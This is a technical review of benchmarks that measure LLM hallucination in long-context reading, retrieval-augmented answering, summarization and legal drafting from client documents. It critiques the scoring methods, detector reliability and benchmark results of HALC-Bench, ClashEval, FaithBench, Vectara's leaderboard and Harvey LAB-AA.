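*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026) does include closed models. It is a test by the research firm AIMultiple, which also sells AI automation services. The test uses 14 transcripts about companies, published after the models' training data ended. For each transcript, the researchers wrote claims about topics it did not cover. One claim is that DocuSign reported carbon emissions of 8,700 metric tons for the fourth quarter of 2026, although the transcript does not discuss emissions. The researchers used a keyword search and a manual review to check that each topic was absent.

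The researchers placed the transcript near the beginning, middle or end of a long text made up largely of other documents, some of which discuss similar metrics for other companies. The correct answer for all 204 claims is "not mentioned."

| | Wrong answers | Tokens tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, searching a file | 0% | 850,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.9% | 1,000,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.4% | 1,000,000 |
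| Kimi K2.6 | 5.4% | 200,000 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5.5% | 150,000 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7.8% | 1,000,000 |
| GLM 5.1 | 12.8% | 200,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.6% | 850,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 1,000,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 32.8% | 1,000,000 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.7% | 250,000 |

The test asks only unanswerable questions, so a program that answered "not mentioned" to everything would get a perfect score. Claude Fable 5's result of zero could therefore reflect excellent reading or excessive caution. RIKER avoids this problem by asking both answerable and unanswerable questions.

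The scoring may also overstate fabrication. Dilmegani interprets a "no" to the claim about DocuSign's emissions as meaning that the transcript gives a different figure, but it could also mean that the transcript does not support the claim. The published results do not show how many of the wrong answers were "no" and how many accepted the false figure. Even accepting the false figure is a different error from those in RIKER, because the model repeats a figure from the question instead of inventing one.

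The models also cannot be ranked fairly, because they read different amounts of text. Claude Fable 5 received the text as a file and searched it with tools instead of reading all of it, so its result partly measures the search.

Still, GPT-5.5 made only about four mistakes on 204 claims in a text of a million tokens. That is good evidence that a model can work with a long context without claiming that missing facts are present. The high error rates of Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini suggest that smaller, cheaper models still have this problem, though the flaws in the scoring make its size uncertain.

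### Passages too thin to answer from

When a RAG search misses the passage with the answer, it usually returns other passages on the same subject, which can make it hard to notice that the answer is missing. Suppose a user asks for the notice period in Kestrel's supply contract, and the search returns only the sentence "Neither party may terminate this agreement except under clause 14.2." The sentence is relevant, but it does not give the notice period.

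*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of passages sufficient if a plausible answer to the question can be drawn from it, even if that answer is false. A passage that mistakenly gave the notice period as 90 days would still be sufficient. People can therefore check for missing information before they know the right answer. Sufficiency labels from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

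The table shows how three models from 2024 answered the questions in those examples, according to the human labels. Of the 115 sets of passages, 63 were sufficient and 52 were not.

| | Sufficient passages: right / wrong / abstained | Insufficient passages: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% / 14% / 2% | 10% / 40% / 50% |
| GPT-4o | 83% / 13% / 5% | 23% / 15% / 62% |
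| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% / 3% / 11% | 10% / 37% / 54% |

Claude rarely gave a wrong answer when the passages were sufficient, but it answered more than a third of the questions wrongly when the passages were insufficient. GPT-4o's rate of wrong answers barely changed. These rates are rough because only 52 questions had insufficient passages.

Joren and colleagues suggest that any passage on the subject may make a model more confident. In one of their comparisons, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without passages and 18.6% with them. Much of that reduction could be desirable, since passages are supplied to let the model answer. More worryingly, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Google's small Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones.

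That comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The 66.1% covers only the questions for which the passages were insufficient, and these may be harder than the rest. Another small model in the study, Mistral 3, gave fewer wrong answers with passages than without on both tests reported for it (59% against 64%, and 44% against 60%). So insufficient passages do not always cause more wrong answers than no passages. There is stronger evidence that models often answer from insufficient passages when they should abstain.

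Refusing to answer whenever the passages are insufficient would lose many correct answers. On standard tests of general knowledge, the larger models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, partly because they had learned the answers in training. Joren and colleagues instead combined a check for sufficiency with the model's own estimate of its confidence, which raised accuracy by up to 10 points on the questions the model answered. For a private contract, always refusing when the passages are insufficient looks better, because the model cannot have learned Kestrel's notice period in training, and a correct guess would still have no support in the documents.

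Training a model to abstain proved harder. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 3 on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 whose passages were insufficient to answer the question. On one of the tests, its abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The other 1,600 examples probably taught it to answer every time.

Newer systems, such as Microsoft's AgenticRAG, search again if the first passages do not answer the question. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which a separate agent lists what is missing before each new search. For a question about a patient's medication, diet and allergies, the agent might list allergies as missing and request a search for "rashes." Google reports that in its own test, the system answered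 90.1% of 824 questions correctly when it had to choose among four document collections. The test measured accuracy on questions with known answers, not how often the system abstains when no further search could help.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) isolates one reason that models fail to notice gaps. The experiment gave four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters school math problems containing a premise that the source did not support. Only some versions of the premise could be used in a calculation. When the premise was unusable, a model might respond that "there is no financial information provided." When the premise was an invented price for the same item, the model used it without comment.

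When the premise was usable, the models flagged the problem 8 to 30 percentage points less often and were 1.5 to 2.3 times as likely to commit to an answer. Madiraju notes that the instructions did not tell the models to reject such premises, so they may have treated the price as a given. Even so, the result suggests that models handle a deleted fact, which is what most tests use, more easily than one replaced by something that looks usable, such as the notice period from another contract.

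### Documents that contradict what the model learned

A document can also contain an answer that conflicts with what the model learned in training. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested such conflicts in *ClashEval* with 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. They asked each question without a document, then with a correct one, and then with versions in which they had changed the answer. They multiplied most figures by factors from 0.1 to 10.

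With correct documents, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 47% to 94% overall, and from 9% to 97% on recent news. The table shows how often four models followed the document when only the document was right and when only their memory was right.

| | Followed a correct document when memory was wrong | Followed a wrong document when memory was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 61% |
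| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 63% |
| Llama 3 | 79% | 53% |

The models were more likely to repeat a wrong figure from a document if it was close to the answer they gave without one. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg according to the reference. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It answered 45 mg when given a document altered to read 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the altered figure was 300 mg. A model may therefore reject a figure with a misplaced decimal point but is less likely to reject one that is 50% too high.

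This tendency can be useful for company figures. If a model remembers Kestrel's 2024 revenue as €398.2 million and the new annual report gives €412.6 million, the model is likely to accept the new figure because the difference is small. But it would probably also accept a typing error of the same size.

Wu and colleagues count following a wrong document as an error, but a lawyer reviewing a contract wants the terms it contains, however unusual they are. For that lawyer, it is more serious if the model ignores a correct document and answers from memory. GPT-4o did this in 4% of the cases where the document was correct and the model's memory was wrong, and gave an answer that matched neither in another 6%.

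The instructions also affect which source the model follows. GPT-4 kept closer to the document when told to follow it strictly than when told to use its judgment. Strict instructions suit a contract, but letting the model use its judgment is safer with a web page of uncertain quality.

Extra documents had mixed effects. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each question, the share of cases in which GPT-4o followed the incorrect document fell from 58% to 38%. But Claude Opus' accuracy with a correct document also fell, from 94% to 84%. This is another sign that unnecessary documents can make answers worse, even when the total length is far below the model's limit.

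The models in *ClashEval* are obsolete, and later findings are less consistent. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier studies with apparently contradictory results. In one, models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time when researchers had swapped a name in the passage. In another, models followed the passage 96% of the time when it was a fluent text written to support the false answer. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence, which suggests that a mistaken report is more likely to mislead a model if it is well written.

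*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents had the least influence on models' answers about facts that change over time or are in dispute. If this holds for company figures, a model might repeat an old revenue figure or the name of a former finance director even when supplied with the new report. None of these studies tested annual reports directly.

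Misleading text in the prompt can still cause newer models to answer incorrectly. *Three Regimes* cites a 2025 study in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions meant to be answered from memory fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt included a plausible but conflicting passage. The passage was a distraction in that test, but the same tendency to rely on supplied text makes documents useful when they are correct.

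## Summaries and answers drawn from a user's own files

Most of the tests described so far asked either questions with one right answer, such as a revenue figure, or trap questions about missing facts. People also upload a folder of files and ask what it contains on a subject. The answer can mislead even if every name and number in it is right, for example by presenting one person's opinion as an established fact.

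### Three hundred documents about TikTok

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested three products on a task that a reporter might have. They collected 300 documents about the US effort to ban TikTok: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They then asked five questions, from very broad to very specific:

- What are the main arguments for a ban?
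- What do the five most comprehensive documents say about TikTok?
- What did the government's orders argue about national security in the court cases?
- How do the Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok v. Garland* and a *Washington Post* article about the case compare?
- What arguments for a ban does the decision contain, point by point, with testimony, data and page numbers?

Each product was asked every question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except ChatGPT, running GPT-5, which accepted only 100 files per project. ChatGPT therefore gave 10 answers, and the others gave 15 each. ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM searched the files, and NotebookLM attached citations to its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro processed all the documents at once, up to about 923,000 tokens.

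One of the researchers checked every answer sentence by sentence and labeled each hallucination by type and severity. A mild hallucination adds a questionable detail to correct information, a moderate one is false but plausible, and an alarming one is badly distorted or invented. Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one hallucination. The ranges in the table are rough 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

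| | Answers with a hallucination | Rate | Plausible range | Hallucinations per affected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 2 of 15 | 13% | 4% to 38% | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 of 15 | 40% | 20% to 64% | 4 |
| ChatGPT | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% | 1.5 |

(The paper's results section gives 6 of 15 for ChatGPT and 4 of 10 for Gemini, but this is almost certainly a mix-up. The method section says that ChatGPT gave 10 answers. The paper also says that five alarming hallucinations were 14% of the total, which implies about 36 in all, and only the counts in the table add up to 36.)

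Fifteen answers are too few to rank the products. If NotebookLM and Gemini had the same true rate, a gap at least this wide would still appear about one time in five. The answers are also not independent, because each product answered the same five questions repeatedly. ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated at every collection size when asked to compare the decision with the article. That question accounts for five of their ten hallucinated answers, and the other five were among 20 answers to the remaining four questions. Even the low ends of ChatGPT's and Gemini's ranges are close to one answer in five, which is far too high for a newspaper to publish their answers unchecked.

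### Confident interpretation

Most of the errors were interpretations that the documents did not support. In one, a senator's opinion from a hearing became an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. Hagar and colleagues call this attribution drift. It could easily happen with company documents too. Suppose Kestrel's annual report says that management expects castings to become cheaper. A summary saying that castings will become cheaper would take every important word from the report but make a claim the report does not support.

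The other common error was an unsupported description of a document, such as a remark that an article was "written for a general audience." Such a remark about a newspaper article is probably true but ungrounded, like the Brno plant example in the first section. The questions may have encouraged these remarks, since a model asked to compare a court decision with a newspaper article will naturally mention their different readers.

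The paper reports several fabricated quotations, so its conclusion that models invent interpretations rather than facts is too strong. In one answer, ChatGPT described a possible ban as US retaliation for Chinese policy and cited a document that contains no such claim. About 23 of the 36 hallucinations were moderate or alarming.

### Summaries of 7,700 articles

A much larger test comes from Vectara, a company that sells retrieval systems and tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that hallucinations are common and that software can find them. Its leaderboard works like this:

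1. The model receives an article and must summarize it using only the information in it, without drawing inferences. The summary may be at most 20% of the article's length.
2. Vectara's detection model, HHEM, compares the summary with the article and gives it a score from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
3. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries below 0.5. Articles that the model refuses to summarize do not count, but Vectara reports the share it did summarize.

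The original test for Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had about 1,000 articles, half of them shorter than about 217 words. By August 2025 the leading models had become hard to tell apart. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 0.7%, and OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort, had a rate of 0.8%.

Later that year Vectara replaced the articles with 7,731 new ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects that include law, medicine and finance. About half are complex, such as a manual page on how a chip's pin settings control how it starts up. Rates rose sharply. When the new set launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, and the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. These rates date from late 2025 and are not a guide to current products, because newer models have since replaced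 the ones tested.

The rise does not mean that models got worse at summarizing. Vectara found higher rates for longer and more complex articles. Longer articles allow longer summaries, and a single error fails the whole summary. Vectara also changed the prompt, so the old and new rates are not directly comparable.

### How often detectors agree with people

All of these rates depend on HHEM being right. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, tested this for an earlier version. Many of them work at Vectara. They had 11 people, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, label summaries by ten models. To make the test hard, they chose articles on which automatic detectors often disagreed. The people marked each problem as one of three kinds:

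- **Unwanted:** The statement contradicts the article, or is neither supported by it nor true.
- **Benign:** The statement is clearly missing from the article, but it is true or reasonable enough that a reader would accept it.
- **Questionable:** People could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, compared with 56% for HHEM-2.1 and 51% for the free version of HHEM. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a detector flags and the share of sound summaries it passes, so random guessing would score 50%.

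These scores understate how well the detectors work on ordinary text, because the researchers picked difficult articles and used HHEM to help pick them. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) also tested detectors on three less selective datasets. When judging whole summaries, the free version of HHEM scored between 64% and 77%, and GPT-4o with a good prompt scored between 80% and 85%. These results are much better than chance, but the error rates are still high for tools that have to distinguish a model with a 10% hallucination rate from one with a 13% rate.

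People also find this work difficult. Agreement among the *FaithBench* labelers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.75 when they chose between a sound summary and an unwanted hallucination. Agreement fell to 0.58 when they could also choose "questionable." Before the labelers discussed their disagreements, it was sometimes as low as 0. The TikTok study relied on one person's labels, so another reader could well have found a different number of hallucinations in the same 40 answers.

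### How the detector changes the rate

Tamber and colleagues propose a better detector, FaithJudge, in which an LLM judge sees other models' summaries of the same article, with hallucinations marked by people, before it grades a new summary. With nine of these examples, o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84% on *FaithBench* articles, compared with 69% at best when it judged whole summaries without examples. The method works only for articles whose summaries people have already annotated, so a law firm could not use it to check a summary of a new contract.

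The table shows how FaithJudge classified 750 summaries that people had labeled.

| Most serious label from people | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 (81%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| No hallucination | 203 | 27 (13%) |

The hallucination rate for these 750 summaries, based on the human labels, is 53% if only unwanted statements count, 62% if questionable ones are added, and 73% if benign ones are added as well. FaithJudge's estimate of 56% is close to the 53% partly because its errors cancel out. It missed 74 unwanted hallucinations and flagged 27 sound summaries.

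Which hallucinations are counted also affects how models rank. In *FaithBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest rate of the ten models when only unwanted hallucinations were counted, but tied for seventh when all kinds were included. In about a fifth of Claude's summaries, the worst problem was a benign addition.

False alarms can make differences between models look smaller. Suppose a detector catches 81% of hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags 13% of sound ones, as FaithJudge did here. A true hallucination rate of 10% would then appear as about 20%, and a true rate of 5% as about 17%. False alarms must be rarer on the full FaithJudge leaderboard, because Gemini 2.5 Flash has a total rate of 6.3% there.

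Detectors also disagree about which models are better. Ten models form 45 pairs. Tamber and colleagues found that FaithJudge put six of these pairs in a different order from the human labels, while Vectara's HHEM leaderboard did so for 16. (Bao and colleagues had earlier judged that the leaderboard's ranking generally matched theirs.)

The most striking contrast is for o3-mini at high reasoning effort, which had a hallucination rate of 0.8% on Vectara's old leaderboard but 12.5% in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). The detector cannot explain the whole difference, because FaithJudge's leaderboard uses the difficult *FaithBench* articles and adds other tasks, from which the researchers removed any source that no model had hallucinated about. Still, the 0.8% figure alone would have given readers a badly misleading idea of how reliable the model's summaries were.

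### Do reasoning models summarize less accurately?

Vectara drew attention to the high hallucination rates of reasoning models. It had reported earlier, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, that R1 hallucinated more than the ordinary model V3.

The leaderboard is weak evidence that reasoning is the cause, because it mostly compares models that differ in many other ways. The pattern also differs under FaithJudge, where two reasoning models, an updated R1 (9.8%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.7%), had lower rates than the non-reasoning models GPT-4.1 (11.9%) and GPT-4o (15.9%).

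A fairer test compares closely related models with and without reasoning. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, which tested 28 models on 1,800 conversations, including meetings, medical consultations and customer service chats. An LLM judge split each summary into single facts and checked them against the conversation. The table shows the share of facts it found supported.

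| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 95.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 96.2% | 95.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 95.5% | 95.5% |

Reasoning made two of the three slightly less accurate and left the third unchanged. But R1's summaries included 71.7% of the key facts in the conversations, compared with 60.1% for V3. For someone who needs to know what a meeting decided, the extra facts probably outweigh an increase of half a percentage point in unsupported claims.

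Vectara counts summaries with at least one unsupported fact, which makes such gaps look larger. The average summary in this study contained about 22 facts. If errors were independent, Qwen's drop from 95.3% to 93.9% of facts supported would raise the share of summaries with at least one unsupported fact from about 65% to 75%. Vectara's prompt also forbids inference, so a reasoning model violates it even by drawing a correct conclusion from the article.

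Other evidence is mixed or weak:

- *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) compared GPT-4.1's ordinary summaries with ones it wrote after step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over eight datasets, one automatic faithfulness score fell from 72.2 to 60.9, but another barely changed (34.1 to 33.0). The first score also moved implausibly between datasets, rising from 41 to 94 on how-to articles and falling from 56 to 7 on scientific papers, so the average is hard to trust.
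- HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* evaluated 37 models in Chinese, including how well they kept to the context they had been given. In the scores that HKU published, Claude 4 Opus fell from 96 to 92 with thinking turned on, while GPT-5 Thinking scored a perfect 100. All the published scores for this part are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 test items. If so, Claude's drop was a single item.
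- *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that small reasoning models were especially prone to unsupported statements when answering from a supplied text. These were more common in the reasoning than in the final answers, so a correct answer could follow from steps that the text did not support.

Reasoning probably makes some models, especially small ones, slightly less faithful to a source. The evidence does not show that reasoning models generally summarize worse, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the detector and on whether the test counts facts or whole summaries.

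### Showing the source next to each statement

Some products link each statement to a passage in the user's files, so the user can check it by comparing it with a single paragraph. Without the link, checking a sentence about TikTok could mean searching 300 documents.

The comparison is most useful for errors that a reader can detect from the passage alone. If "Senator X said the app is dangerous" is shortened to "the app is dangerous" in the summary, the lost attribution is obvious next to the source. The link has to lead to a specific passage, though. ChatGPT gave a source for its false claim about retaliation, but a reader would have had to go through the whole document to establish that the claim was not there.

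Links help less when the error depends on something outside the linked passage. A quoted paragraph may support a sentence that the next page contradicts, and readers can't tell from the links that the summary left out an important document. A general description of a document's purpose or audience is also hard to check against any one passage.

Hagar and colleagues attribute NotebookLM's lower error rate partly to its citations and advise newsrooms to choose tools that require them. The advice is sensible, but the study can't show that citations reduced errors, because NotebookLM also differed from the other products in its model and search method, and its error rate came from only 15 answers. The study also did not measure whether readers who had citations caught more mistakes.

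The closest evidence on that point comes from people who labeled summaries for research. Bao and colleagues built a tool that highlighted the article sentences most similar to whatever part of the summary a labeler selected, because modern models reword so much that searching for exact phrases often fails. Zhou and colleagues gave their reviewers similar highlights to make checking long conversations less mentally taxing. Both teams evidently found highlights useful, but neither compared checking with and without them. The *FaithBench* labelers had the highlights during the first round, when their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. Finding the right passage saves time, but people can still disagree about whether it supports the statement.

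## Legal drafts written from a client's documents

A model that writes a long legal document from a client's file, such as a client memo or a report for the people negotiating a deal, can make claims the file does not support or leave out things the client needs to know. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 measures both failures. Artificial Analysis runs this benchmark with Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. The benchmark has 120 private tasks, five in each of 24 practice areas.

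### A report on the sale of a software company

Harvey has also published tasks of the same kind. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes one about the planned $458 million purchase of the fictional company Crestview Software Solutions. Many contracts contain a change-of-control clause, which gives the other party certain rights if the company changes hands. For example, a customer might be able to cancel, or a lender might have to consent to the sale. In a short instruction, a law firm partner asks the agent to find these clauses, assess the risk to the deal, recommend next steps and draft a memo for the deal team and the board.

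The file contains eight important contracts and other papers that may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. The instruction does not identify the relevant documents, so the agent has to read them to find out. Artificial Analysis shows what appears to be the same task, with 19 files.

Harvey planted nine legal issues in the file and wrote 57 pass-or-fail criteria to test whether a draft deals with them. One of the easier criteria requires the draft to note that the file's Pinnacle license stops being exclusive after a change of control. Harder ones require it to add up the total financial exposure, set out a timeline for obtaining consents and waivers, and reconcile the contracts' different definitions of "change of control." Because the definitions differ, the same sale could trigger one clause and not another.

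A draft completes the task only if it meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report covering eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the terms of the deal or emerge after it closes. This is a good reason to be strict about risks, but the criteria also cover formatting choices, so a draft can fail because of a flaw that doesn't endanger the deal.

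### How the scoring works

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the procedure for the private tasks:

1. The agent receives the instruction and the client's documents on an isolated computer without internet access. It has up to 200 turns to read the files, run code and write the draft.
2. Three LLM judges (GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5) grade the draft on every criterion. Each task has between 44 and 90 criteria, with a median of 55.
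3. In a separate check, GPT-6 Sol compares the draft with the client's documents and lists statements that appear to be false, with evidence for each.
4. A second stage of this check reexamines every item on the list. It upholds, dismisses or merges each one and decides whether it is material or minor.
5. The draft's score is the share of judges who found that it met every criterion. If it contains a material hallucination, the score is zero.

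A draft scores two-thirds if two judges pass it on every criterion and the third fails it on one. A material hallucination would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Minor hallucinations are errors unlikely to affect the legal interpretation, and they do not change the score.

The hallucination check looks for statements that contradict the documents, material attributed to documents that do not contain it, and specific claims about the client's matter that have no basis in the file. It does not cover case law, statutes or legal doctrine. The table shows how the check would apply to some hypothetical errors in a report on Crestview.

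| Error in the draft | Does the hallucination check cover it? |
|---|---|
| It states that the Pinnacle license stays exclusive after the sale. | Yes. The license contradicts this. |
| It quotes a sentence that the license does not contain. | Yes. |
| It reports that Pinnacle has agreed to waive its rights, which no document mentions. | Yes. |
| It does not mention the Pinnacle license. | No, but it fails one or more criteria. |
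| It cites an invented court decision on change-of-control clauses. | No. It might fail a criterion, depending on what the criteria require. |

The three invented quotations in *Farris* were attributed to court decisions and the commentary on the Sentencing Guidelines, so this check would not have counted them. A model with a low hallucination rate on the benchmark represents the client's documents accurately, but its legal citations could still be false.

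### Results for November 2026

The table shows selected results from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a leaderboard whose newest models date from November 2026. The last column is the average number of material hallucinations per task, multiplied by the 120 tasks. These totals are approximate because the published averages are rounded and exclude runs that produced no usable draft.

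| | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Approximate total over 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 | 4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 | 7 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 | 74 |
| Grok 4.7 (Xhigh) | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 | 89 |
| Qwen4 Max | 9.4% | 91.2% | 0.36 | 43 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 | 202 |
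| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | 90 |

("Max" and "Xhigh" are settings for how much the model reasons.)

GPT-6.2 Astra made about one material hallucination for every 17 tasks, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 made more than three for every two tasks. Yet Muse Spark met the largest share of criteria among the 15 entries listed, so a lawyer who checked the drafts only against a list of expected points would have rated it best.

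This may be because drafts that make more claims are likely to meet more of the criteria and also to contain more false statements. But Astra for Law met nearly as many criteria as Muse Spark with about one-fiftieth as many material hallucinations.

GPT-6 Astra answered about 19 of every 100 questions wrongly on the first version of AA-Omniscience, which tests memory. When writing from a client's documents, it made only about four material hallucinations in 120 tasks. The two tests differ in too many ways to measure the effect of the documents, but a memory test seems to reveal little about this kind of work, since a model that often guesses from memory can evidently keep to the documents it is given.

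### Why the average is not the share of bad drafts

Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 0.75 material hallucinations per draft, but this average doesn't show what share of its drafts contained one. Its 90 or so hallucinations could be spread over 90 drafts with one each, which would be 75% of the drafts, or over nine drafts with ten each, which would be 7.5%. The difference matters a great deal to a law firm, because in the second case most drafts would be sound and a few would be unusable.

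The average number of material hallucinations per draft sets an upper limit on the share of drafts affected, because every affected draft has at least one. At most about 6% of GPT-6.2 Astra's drafts had a material hallucination, and at most 75% of Fable's did.

Muse Spark's average is above one, so it doesn't limit the share of drafts that could contain material hallucinations. Its score of 8.9% does, because a draft with a material hallucination scores zero. At least 8.9% of its drafts must have had none, which leaves at most 91% affected.

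If hallucinations occurred independently and equally often in every task, the share of drafts with at least one would be 1 − e^(−*m*), where *m* is the average number per task. That would be about 6% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 53% for Fable and 81% for Muse Spark. The true shares for Fable and Muse Spark are probably lower, because some tasks are harder than others and misunderstanding one contract can produce several false statements in the same draft.

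### Most drafts fail because of what they miss

GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8% of the criteria but scored only 15.0%. Hallucinations can explain little of that gap. Ignoring them would have raised the score by only about six points, to 21%, even if every draft with a material hallucination had otherwise been perfect. The model lost the other 79 points almost entirely because drafts missed at least one criterion.

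A model that meets 93.8% of a typical 55 criteria misses three or four per draft on average. If these misses were spread at random, only about 3% of drafts would be complete (0.938 to the power of 55). The actual share was five times as high, so the misses must be concentrated in some tasks.

A draft can miss a criterion by leaving something out, giving the wrong dollar amount or rating a serious risk as minor, and the published results do not separate these errors. Wrong amounts that contradict the file would also count as hallucinations. Because there were so few material hallucinations, most of GPT-6.2 Astra's misses are probably points it left out, treated too briefly or judged differently from Harvey's experts.

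More reasoning seems to help with these misses. GPT-6.2 Astra met 90.5% of criteria at the medium setting and 93.8% at the maximum, and its score rose from 8.1% to 15.0%. Its cost per task rose from $2.49 to $6.35. Its material hallucinations were rare at every setting, between 0.03 and 0.06 per task. Fable's score hardly changed between the same two settings (6.4% and 7.2%), although its cost per task rose from $9.67 to $39.84.

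To find an omission, a reader has to start with the documents and ask what the draft should have included. Links from each sentence in the draft to a source passage help a reader find unsupported claims, but not omissions. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) therefore treats the two as separate problems to bring to a reviewer's attention when a model summarizes sworn testimony.

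In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM, which worked from a small set of relevant briefs. They found problems in 66% of the outputs. Some outputs contained false citations or referred to the sources incorrectly. Others missed the legal context, or were incomplete, wordy or off topic. The 66% counts all of these problems, so it is not a hallucination rate, and it is unclear how much of it came from invented material.

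Agents that check their own drafts tend to do better. In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026), Grupen and colleagues analyzed how agents worked through Harvey's tasks in May 2026. Agents that checked and then revised a draft scored 1.5 percentage points higher on average, while those that never reviewed their drafts scored 1.2 points lower. These differences are large, since the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.7, completed only 7.1% of tasks. Returning to the source documents after drafting was associated with a smaller gain of 0.3 points.

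These figures do not show that checking caused the improvement. Better models may check more often, and easier tasks may leave an agent more time to revise. The analysis also predates the hallucination check, so it measures complete drafts, not false statements.

### The same tasks without a hallucination check

The testing company Vals AI also runs Harvey's 120 private tasks but does not penalize hallucinations. Its leaderboard, *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), averages the verdicts of two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gives credit for a task only if the draft meets every criterion. The table compares its results from November 19, 2026, with those of Artificial Analysis.

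| | Score without hallucination check (Vals AI) | Score with hallucination check (Artificial Analysis) | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.1% | 11.1% | 0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

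(Vals AI lists Muse Wonder Full as "Wonder Full.")

The three OpenAI models, which rarely hallucinated, scored about the same on both leaderboards. Muse Wonder Full, Qwen4 Max and Grok 4.7 scored 9 to 12 points lower on the leaderboard that counted hallucinations against them, which moved them from above GPT-6.2 Astra to below it. Fable was an exception, scoring slightly higher on that leaderboard.

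Vals AI warns that the two sets of results are not comparable, because the judges, tools and instructions differ. The drops could therefore have other causes. But stricter grading overall would have lowered the OpenAI models' scores too, so the hallucination check probably caused much of the change. If so, people who rely on a test that grades only coverage can choose the wrong model for legal work.

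### An OpenAI model looks for the hallucinations

The eight OpenAI entries in Artificial Analysis' top 15 have between 0.03 and 0.09 material hallucinations per task, while the seven entries from other companies have between 0.36 and 1.68. OpenAI also makes GPT-6 Sol, the model that checks for hallucinations.

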